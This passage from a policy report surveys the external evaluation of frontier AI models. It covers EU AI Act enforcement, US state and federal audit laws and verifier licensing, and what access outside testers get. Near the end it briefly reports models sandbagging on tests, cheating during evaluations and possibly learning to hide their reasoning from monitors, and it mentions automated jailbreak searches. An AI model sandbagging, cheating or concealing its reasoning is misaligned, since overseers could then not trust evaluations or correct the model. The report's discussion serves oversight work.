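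Researchers and campaigners who wanted to keep the requirement argued that nobody should have to rely on a developer's own account of its most dangerous models. Some also wanted more staff for the AI Office so that it could judge what the companies sent it. The drafters recommended expanding the office's safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200.

The industry had a reasonable legal argument, because Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators and a voluntary code is an odd place to create a new duty. But the article does require methods that reflect the state of the art, and by 2025 several leading developers were already using outside evaluators, so it would have been hard to describe good practice without including them.

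The final version of July 2025 kept the requirement, but no longer named the AI Office as a possible tester before release and exempted companies that could not find a qualified evaluator. It also defined independence and specified what evaluators need in order to do their work, which the first draft had left vague. The drafters said they had faced "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints, but considered the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. CSET suggested that the chapter might also influence what people expect of frontier developers outside Europe.

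### Who signed

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller developers, such as Aleph Alpha and Pleias. The safety chapter is relevant only to signatories that have a model with systemic risk, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of how many companies have to find outside evaluators.

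xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It praised the emphasis on safety but objected to the rest, especially the provisions on copyright. For outside testing this makes no difference, because the requirement is in the chapter that xAI accepted.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Kaplan said in July 2025 that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta had still not signed a year later, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are also missing from the Commission's list of signatories.

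These companies must still comply with Article 55 if they offer systemic-risk models in the EU, but they can use other methods of doing so. Meta might therefore argue that thorough internal testing is enough. The Commission could reply that most of Meta's competitors have accepted outside evaluation as part of good practice. Meta would be an obvious test case if the Commission wants to establish how much of the appendix applies to a company that never signed it, because the Future of Life Institute found a gap in Meta's record on outside testing.

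### Did the 2026 amendments change anything?

The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, delayed the Act's rules on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, to December 2027 or August 2028. It did not delay the duties on general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. An unofficial guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists 11 changes and concludes that the law rolled back nothing already in force.

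The amendments removed the Commission's power to give a code of practice formal legal approval through an implementing act, but companies can still rely on a code that has been assessed as adequate. They also extended the AI Office's sole responsibility to some products built on general-purpose models, where the same corporate group develops both the model and the product. The amendments leave Article 55 and the Code's requirement for outside evaluators in place.

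### What the AI Office can do

Before August 2026, the Commission relied on AI companies to give it access to their models voluntarily. In May, OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but Anthropic had not made a similar offer for its Mythos model after four or five meetings. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that UK AISI was then the only public body in Europe to have tested Mythos directly, although Britain had no AI law to enforce.

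The European Commission can now use Article 91 of the AI Act to require a company to hand over any documents and other information necessary to assess compliance. It sets a deadline and warns the company about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require the company to reduce the risks, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

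The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) followed in July with detailed rules. The Commission can demand access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that training produces) and everything the company's own employees can use. The company may have to switch off logging so that it cannot watch what the testers do. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the company has broken the Act.

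When the Commission appoints experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with the company concerned or any other developer over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts do not automatically disqualify an expert. The rule should help keep out contractors who are friendly to developers, but it could also make experienced testers hard to find, because many have worked for developers. The Commission can also appoint members of the Act's scientific panel directly.

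### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal questions on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Two days later, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. One set of questions covered copyright and training data. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the other covered safety, security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations.

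Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later said that the safety questions had gone to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies. In the interview reported in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, she added that the Commission had sent guidance on how to carry out an external evaluation. She said evaluators needed great expertise and enough time because the models had become hard to assess.

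This guidance could matter more than the questions. Appendix 3.5 relies on words such as "adequate" and "appropriate", and companies will probably follow the regulator's interpretation of them if ignoring it might lead to a fine. The guidance could also make evaluations of different companies' models easier to compare.

On 11 September, after several incidents in which AI agents had entered other organisations' systems, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told the developers to "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in public in response to specific incidents.

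By early December, the publicly known enforcement steps were still mostly questions and warnings. This is normal early on because the Commission usually needs to know what a company has done before it can order changes. Campaigners want it to move quickly. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that promotes AI risk management, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years, and that the Commission should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

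The Commission also has reasons for caution. Most of the developers it would need to discipline are American, and President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law. A fine for not having an outside evaluation would also invite a court challenge, and judges might then have to decide whether Article 55 requires outside evaluators at all. The Commission's strongest first case would probably be against a signatory that had promised to use outside evaluators and could not justify failing to do so.

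## American laws and bills that require outside audits

No federal law in the United States requires AI developers to let outsiders check their work. Three states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed safety laws for frontier developers, but only the Illinois law requires an outside audit, starting in 2028. A bill in Congress would go further than any of them, but it would stop states from setting their own audit rules.

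The laws and bills differ mainly in how much they leave to an outsider's judgement. California and New York require a company to disclose how it uses outside evaluators. In Illinois, an auditor will check whether a company followed the rules, including those it wrote for itself. Under the federal bill, the largest developers would also have to hire a government-licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions reduce the danger enough.

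### Disclosure in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators.

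The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover bias or misinformation.

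New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is very similar to California's law. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out a few differences in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. For example, New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Lawmakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions but makes them disclose the evidence, so that later laws can be based on better information.

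Neither state requires a company to use outside evaluators. If Tarn did all the testing of Tarn 4 itself, it could say so in its report and still comply. The laws do make exaggeration riskier. If Tarn claimed outside testing that never happened, California could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. Unlike the FTC, the state would not have to show that the claim was likely to mislead consumers. But it would first have to discover that the claim was false, and nobody outside Tarn has to check the report.

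### How earlier audit clauses disappeared

California came close to requiring audits two years before Illinois did. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. From 2026, their developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance with the bill's safety duties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it selected models by their size and cost and ignored whether people used them in risky settings. His veto message did not single out the audits.

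In July 2025, Wiener's next bill, SB 53, still required annual audits, but only from 2030. The legislature removed the requirement in September, and Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. New York's RAISE Act, as introduced in March 2025, also required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but the version that the legislature passed in June did not.

In both states, the sponsors needed the signature of a governor who might refuse, and faced an industry that had campaigned against SB 1047. Audits were among the more expensive duties in each bill, and few firms could have carried them out, so dropping them was an obvious concession.

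The idea survived in Illinois, where the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), a bill from February 2025, already called for a yearly outside report on whether a developer had followed its own safety protocol. The law that Illinois eventually passed also borrows from SB 1047. Like that bill, it requires the auditor to assess a company's internal controls, including whether the company has given senior staff real authority over safety.

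### The Illinois audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It uses the same two thresholds as California, 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue. Most of the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duty to publish a framework begins on 1 January 2028. The duty to hire an auditor begins on that same date or 90 days after a company first passes the thresholds, whichever is later.

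The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), the version of the bill from May, requires some AI companies to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. For example, it would cover a company that takes in $800 million a year and has spent $2 billion on AI over the past three years. The auditor must be competent to do the work, which includes having employed or contracted people with technical expertise in frontier safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The company may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result.

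The auditor writes a report on whether Tarn has "substantially complied", describes any significant departures and the reasons for them, and recommends improvements. The report also assesses Tarn's internal controls, explains the methods used, and lists the people involved and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it.

The audit seems to cover only the Act's section on safety frameworks. Levi and colleagues describe it as a check on the Act's obligations in general, but DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) limits it to that section, and the May text supports the narrower reading. In the May text, the section also covers the reports on new models and a ban on misleading statements about risk, but the duty to report incidents is in a separate section. An auditor could therefore give Tarn a clean report without checking whether it had told the state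 about an accident on time.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, Tarn must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Tarn makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must explain them as far as those concerns allow. DLA Piper found no provision that gives any state body an explicit right to the full report. If Tarn redacted an embarrassing passage as a trade secret, officials might see only its explanation for doing so. The attorney general could perhaps obtain the passage in a lawsuit, but would need a reason to sue.

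Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. A large developer that fails to hire an auditor or publish the report can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Tarn takes in more than $3 million every two days, so the publicity would probably deter it more than the fine.

The first public audit could also come late, because the May text requires a company to hire an auditor each year but sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. If Tarn signed a contract in December 2028, the audit might not be public until well into 2029.

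### Private regulators with a government licence

An auditor in Illinois largely accepts the company's framework as written. Suppose Tarn's framework says that before each release it will give the model a twenty-question quiz about pathogens and treat any score under 90% as safe. The auditor would check that Tarn gave Tarn 4 the quiz and acted on the score, and could find full compliance even though biologists would not rely on such a test.

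To catch this, somebody has to judge the framework itself. Legislators could write tests into law, but they would soon be out of date. Government officials could judge each company's methods, but AI companies can outbid the government for the staff this would require. In 2019 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a third approach called "regulatory markets". The government decides the result it wants, such as a sufficiently low risk of catastrophe. It then licenses private bodies that compete to oversee companies, and withdraws the licence of any that do it badly. Recent laws and bills call these bodies independent verification organisations (IVOs).

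Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that has done most to promote IVOs, argues that competition will lead them to improve their methods faster than lawmakers could. But IVOs could also compete by being lenient, since a developer that can choose its verifier has a reason to choose an undemanding one. Because catastrophes are rare, a careless verifier might keep its licence for years before being exposed. The system therefore depends heavily on how closely the government checks the verifiers' work.

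California adopted part of this approach in 2026. According to the state's announcement, carried by Random Lengths News, SB 813 sets up a framework for IVOs that can assess AI systems for safety and risk, and AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The announcement does not mention a duty for developers to hire an IVO or a registered auditor. Illinois will require audits but will not have a register of who may carry them out. Virginia has passed SB 384, which only tells officials to study whether IVOs would work.

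### The FRONTIER Act

The idea of requiring outside audits first appeared in Congress in the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months. The sponsors split up the draft because it covered so many subjects that as many as eight House committees would have had to consider it. They put the safety rules in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they introduced on 23 July.

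The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations into tiers, according to their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years:

| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | None, but it must report on each new model |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Annual compliance audit |
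| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Annual compliance audit and continuing assessment by an IVO |

A company has to pass both figures to enter a tier. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion on a dangerous model but had not yet sold anything would therefore be exempt from both kinds of outside check, and from the Illinois audit, which also depends on revenue.

The federal bill's annual audit closely follows the Illinois wording, but a new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. The twenty-question quiz might then fail even a compliance audit, because the framework itself would break federal rules. The penalty could also be much higher, at up to $1 million for each day a violation continues. If Tarn hired its auditor 90 days late, it could owe up to $90 million.

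### What an IVO would decide

An IVO would judge whether a very large developer's framework, management, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as precautions good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. The assessment would cover models the company uses only internally as well as those it sells.

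This standard is much harder to apply than a compliance check because the verifier would have to estimate both a model's risks and its benefits, and no established method exists for either. It could also lead a verifier to accept a risk that many people would reject. Suppose a verifier estimates that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills a million people. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year. If the same model speeds up medical research enough to save 5,000 lives a year, its benefits are fifty times its risk, and on a literal reading the precautions are acceptable. The under secretary could narrow the problem by setting minimum requirements for assessments, but the definition would still allow a more useful model to be more dangerous.

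Suppose Tarn grew tenfold and had to hire an IVO. The process would run as follows:

1. **Report.** At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to Tarn and the under secretary at the same time, so Tarn cannot ask for changes before officials see it.
2. **Reply.** Tarn has 14 days to tell the IVO what it has done, or will do, about the recommended corrections.
3. **Opinion.** The IVO has seven days to state whether those actions are enough.
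4. **Disclosure.** Within 30 days of receiving the report, Tarn sends the government its own account, including the IVO's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

If a new ability or a change to the model undermined an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have seven days to report that too. The under secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, including one to reproduce an earlier finding. This power could be the best protection against lenient verifiers, because officials could have a second IVO repeat the first one's work.

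The bill gives officials less power over a company that receives a bad report. Tarn would break the law if it refused the IVO access, missed a deadline or misrepresented its response, but the bill sets no penalty for declining a recommended correction. If Tarn wrote back that it disagreed and the IVO called that response inadequate, both documents could go to the government, but nobody would have the power to order the correction. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix such gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

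### Emergency orders

If an IVO concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the model to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then choose whether to suspend or restrict the model's development, sale or internal use.

If the IVO reached its conclusion on 1 March, the referral would be due by 4 March. The secretary could issue a provisional order on 5 March, without first warning Tarn if the danger left no time. Tarn would have until 15 March to request a hearing, and if it waited until that day, the secretary would have until 14 April to decide the case. The provisional order would expire on 19 April unless the secretary replaced it with a final order based on a written finding. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and deliberate violations could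 bring up to ten years in prison.

Tarn could challenge the provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. Six weeks without ordinary judicial review is a long time for a company whose main product is off the market. But Tarn would learn what the government thought was wrong, which the government did not explain in its export-control letter to Anthropic in June 2026.

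The bill would make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That might not have prevented the June letter, since the government could have cited a different reason, such as the risk of foreigners using the models.

### Protection from lawsuits

The FRONTIER Act would make it very hard to sue a licensed IVO if a model it had assessed caused a catastrophe. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. An IVO that had met its obligations and followed the government's rules could not be found guilty of such misconduct. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects the makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products.

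Supporters of such a shield can argue that nobody would do the work without it. A verifier with forty employees could face claims for billions of dollars after a single disaster, and insurers might refuse to cover it. A verifier that feared such claims might also write reports too cautious to be informative.

The argument against the shield is that the threat of a lawsuit encourages care. Without that threat, an IVO that overlooked something through simple negligence would mainly risk losing its licence. The bill requires the under secretary to revoke the licence if models the IVO verified fail to meet the standard, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This gives the IVO a reason to report problems, but it does not compensate anyone who is injured.

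The shield does not cover the developer, so a victim could still sue the company that made the model. By contrast, California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have helped developers of certified models defend themselves against claims for injury and property damage. Critics objected that a company could buy legal protection from a private body that depended on its fees. Protecting a verifier is easier to justify, because the developer has far more control over the danger and usually far more money to pay for the damage.

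### What Tarn would owe

At its original size, with $800 million in annual revenue and $2 billion of AI spending over three years, Tarn would have these duties:

| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Outside check that Tarn owes |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | None, but Tarn must disclose how it uses outside evaluators |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | None, with similar disclosure if Tarn 4 cost more than $100 million in computing |
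| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; audits from 2028 | Annual compliance audit |
| California SB 813 | Signed | None that the state has announced |
| Great American AI Act | Draft, since split up | Licensed audit every six months |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House | Annual compliance audit, no IVO |

Between June and July, Tarn dropped out of the group of companies that would need a licensed verifier. The FRONTIER Act puts it in the large tier because its revenue over three years is about $2.4 billion and it has spent more than $1 billion on AI. Both amounts are far below the thresholds for the very large tier, which probably only a handful of companies would reach.

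Concentrating on those companies makes sense while there are few qualified verifiers, and the companies that spend the most usually have the most capable models. But the risk comes from the model, and if Tarn found a cheaper way to train one as capable as its competitors', no IVO would have to examine it. The bill lets the under secretary raise the financial thresholds but not lower them, so Congress would have to change the law to cover Tarn.

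### Should federal law replace state law?

The FRONTIER Act would override state law on transparency about catastrophic risks, third-party auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States could not adopt or enforce any rule that places "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in these areas. They could still protect minors, regulate how people use AI and apply general laws on matters such as privacy. Despite the word "new", the clause appears to cover existing laws, because the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of laws it targets.

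The bill could leave a gap between state and federal audits. Pre-emption would start when the bill became law, since it sets no later date, but large developers would have a year to publish frameworks and hire auditors. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, Illinois could not enforce the audit due to start in January 2028, and the federal audit might not begin until July 2028. Very large developers might not need an IVO until 2029, because the government would first have to write the rules and license one.

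Technology companies want uniform rules because complying with fifty sets would be expensive. The trade association CCIA, whose European branch opposed the EU's Code, estimates that pre-empting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure rests on the association's own assumptions. The figure also covers state AI laws in general, and states enacted 131 of those in 2025.

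The case for uniformity is much weaker for frontier safety. The three state laws are so similar that DLA Piper describes them as an emerging national standard. Matt Schruers, CCIA's chief executive, warned at a debate on 1 December that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). But the audit and framework duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A better argument for a federal law is that the federal government knows more about weapons and cyberattacks than an emergency management agency in Illinois does.

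Opponents of pre-emption mostly object to losing state protections before Congress has shown that it can replace them. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote against the three-year freeze on state laws in the Great American AI Act. At the December debate, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, said, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." The FRONTIER Act covers fewer kinds of state law, but its ban has no end date. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged that pre-emption would make it do more harm than good.

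On 19 November Trahan moved towards the critics by outlining a revision under which federal law would set only a minimum, so more protective state laws would survive. The revision would also let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, which would close the gap that Fathom complained about. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November. Someone would still have to decide which law is more protective, and the answer could differ by company. The federal bill would require an audit of a company with $100 million in revenue and heavy AI spending, but Illinois would not. The reverse is true for a company with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent only $900 million on AI over three years.

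### OpenAI, Anthropic and the White House

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, arguing that Congress should set the rules for frontier safety. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state requirements if they had signed the EU's Code or a federal safety agreement. Its president, Greg Brockman, became a major donor to Leading the Future, a political group that campaigned against Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly.

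By 2026 OpenAI was helping to shape state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic took part in negotiations over the Illinois law. The two companies therefore helped to negotiate the terms of an annual audit that they themselves face. SB 1047 would have required the same kind of audit, so OpenAI's participation is a real change. In July Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, described the strategy as "reverse federalism", in which matching state laws create a national standard before Congress acts.

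Anthropic has supported state laws for longer. In 2024 it asked for changes to SB 1047, then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and in September 2025 it endorsed SB 53. The transparency law it proposed in July 2025 would have required safety frameworks and system cards but not outside audits, so Anthropic too went beyond its earlier public proposal in the Illinois negotiations.

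The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI developers. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funding. In February 2026 the White House told a Utah senator that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill on safety plans and incident reports, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Utah Senate after a House committee passed it unanimously.

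The administration had less success in Illinois, where Pritzker signed SB 315 despite its opposition. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor a federal agency can override state laws without Congress. The president can still use executive orders to discourage states by threatening lawsuits or withholding money, but the Illinois audit requirement stays in force unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it.

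Congress seems unlikely to do so soon. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined AI bill in December. Neither chamber has passed the bill, and it will lapse when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 unless both do so first. Its sponsors could reintroduce it, but Democrats will then control Congress and may want stronger safeguards. None of the three speakers at the December debate was confident that a comprehensive AI law would pass within a year.

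### California's recommendations of November 2026

California may move first. In September 2026 Newsom asked a group of experts, including Hadfield, to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws, and told agencies to speed up work on SB 813 and AB 1405. The recommendations, which Newsom published on 18 November, would go well beyond requiring disclosure. The state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing and verification throughout a model's training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI without human input.

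An Illinois auditor may not examine a model until long after its release, but California's plan could let independent testers examine it while the company is still training it. The plan would also replace many of the company's own rules with state standards. SB 813 and AB 1405 could supply the licensed verifiers and registered auditors for this work, if enough qualify.

These are recommendations, and the legislature would have to turn most of them into law. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so a new governor will decide whether to sign any resulting bills. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop California from requiring independent testing for catastrophic risks, because it reserves auditing and verification, among other areas, for federal law. It does not reserve emergency shutdowns, so California might still be able to order a model switched off even if it could not make the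 developer hire the outside testers most likely to notice the danger.

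## What outside testers are allowed to see, and for how long

What external testers can find out about a model depends mostly on what the developer lets them use, read and publish. A company can truthfully report that outsiders tested its new model whether it let one biologist use the public chatbot for a weekend or gave a team of ten a month with several versions of the model, the internal test records and the engineers who built it.

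The argument that black-box access is not enough for rigorous audits goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues. A tester with black-box access can put questions to a model and read its answers, but cannot see how the model produces them. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, repeats the main objections: testers can try only a limited number of questions, their assumptions influence which ones they try, and they may misjudge why the model answered as it did.

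### Which version of the model

A tester who has only the public version of a model can learn at most what an ordinary customer can get from it. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because its filters blocked some test questions or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. A low score could have come from Fable 5 itself, the filters or Opus 4.8.

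Switching off the filters removes part of this confusion. OpenAI did so for SecureBio, a group that tests models for biological risks, when it examined GPT-5.5 before release. But a model can still refuse without a filter because it was trained to. Testers therefore also need a "helpful-only" version, which answers even harmful requests, to distinguish ignorance from refusal. They still need the finished version to assess how well the safeguards work.

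Testers also need to see the model's raw written reasoning, its "chain of thought". A model may deliberately do badly on a test ("sandbagging"), and its answers alone would look like those of a weaker model. When METR tested GPT-5, it used AI to review the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), this helped it determine that GPT-5 was probably not sandbagging, and exposed many cases of cheating. The method works only while models reason openly. Training models against their chain of thought could teach them to hide their intentions, so METR approves of OpenAI's practice of not doing so.

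### Inside the model

Suppose Tarn 4 gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A company with millions of users needs to know about answers that rare, but a tester who can only ask questions would need about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. A language model writes by giving each possible next word, or piece of a word, a probability. A tester who can see these probabilities can multiply them for each successive word of the answer to estimate its likelihood directly, though only for wordings the tester has already thought of.

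Testers learn more if they can also fine-tune the model. A little extra training can bring out abilities that questions alone do not, which gives a better idea of the worst a determined attacker could do. Few outside groups have the equipment to do this at scale. Before OpenAI released its open models, gpt-oss, it did the fine-tuning itself and asked outsiders to review its methods and results. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that some of their recommendations changed the final procedure and that the company published its reasons for rejecting others. Such a review can show that an experiment was badly designed, but the Frontier Model Forum points out that it cannot catch mistakes that emerge only when someone runs the test.

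Full "white-box" access lets testers watch and change the model's internal calculations. They could look for patterns that accompany lying, for instance, or alter the calculations to see whether a hidden ability appears. Researchers have found harmful behaviour this way in models whose weights anyone can download. In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues concluded in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators had not yet tried these methods on closed models.

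### Documents, staff and computing power

Background information can change how testers interpret a result. If Tarn uses the system prompt, its standing instructions to the model, to make the model avoid chemistry, a tester who has not read the prompt may wrongly conclude that the model can't do chemistry. Testers who know which subjects Tarn removed from the training data know where to look for gaps, and those who have Tarn's own test results can check whether theirs are out of line.

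METR (2026) depended on information from OpenAI, the company it was checking, to reach a conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol. It tried to estimate how long a task the model could complete half the time, measuring length by the time a person would need. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR trusted neither figure. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, partly because of other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

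Staff can explain what the documents leave out. For a review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR received answers to more than two dozen questions. Written answers help an outsider follow the company's reasoning. Interviews with people in several departments can also reveal whether the company follows its policies when a launch is close, which the outsider would otherwise have to take on trust.

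Testers' computing budgets limit how thoroughly they can search for flaws. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. An outside group with 100 such chips would need almost ten months to match that. Outsiders don't have to repeat the company's search, but if they find nothing on a small computing budget, they can conclude little about what an attacker with a large one could find.

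### Permission to publish

OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. One requires testers to submit any publication for written approval and treats the output of unreleased models as confidential. Another lets them publish academic work based on the released version of a model, but they still need approval to publish results from other versions. Its confidentiality terms end after two years, except for trade secrets. Under this second contract, a biologist who had tested both versions of Tarn 4 could publish academic work about the released version but would need Tarn's permission to publish results from the helpful-only version.

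OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would not use the review to approve conclusions about risk, and the review did not lead METR to change any conclusions. But METR told readers that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, and that they should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

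The absence of a critical report is mildly reassuring if testers are free to publish, but if the developer can veto publication, it may also mean that the developer withheld permission. A deadline for the developer's review would help, as would a rule that the developer may remove secrets but not conclusions. The EU's Code generally limits delays to 30 business days, but only for tests of models already on sale.

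### Three levels of access

Laws and pledges often call for "sufficient" or "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels to make such words more precise, each adding to the one before:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Questions and answers, raw reasoning, early and helpful-only versions, filters on or off | System prompt, outline of the training data, company's statements about its own tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
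| AL2, grey-box | Fine-tuning, word probabilities, responses of the filters | Tool settings, detailed test methods | At least 20 business days | "State of the art" |
| AL3, white-box | Internal calculations, custom training methods, the filters themselves | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for models with significantly greater capabilities, and AL3 for the biggest jumps in capability or when the decision to release depends on the result. They think companies can readily provide AL2, because contracts and controlled connections can deal with most of the remaining security risks.

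The last column is their interpretation of the Code, and they warn that meeting one of these standards does not guarantee compliance. They based the levels largely on what companies had already disclosed. That makes AL1 realistic, but it is a weak basis for a minimum, because "best practice" would fall if every company gave testers less. Some details do come from the Code, which suggests the 20 days and requires companies to share the system prompt, training data and past test results where appropriate.

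The labels for levels of access are not yet standard either. Hurel and colleagues adopt the same three levels but put raw reasoning and system prompts in AL2. Brundage and colleagues include word probabilities in black-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count them as grey-box. Until people agree on the terms, a report on outside testing should list what the testers could access as well as name the level.

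### How much confidence an audit can give

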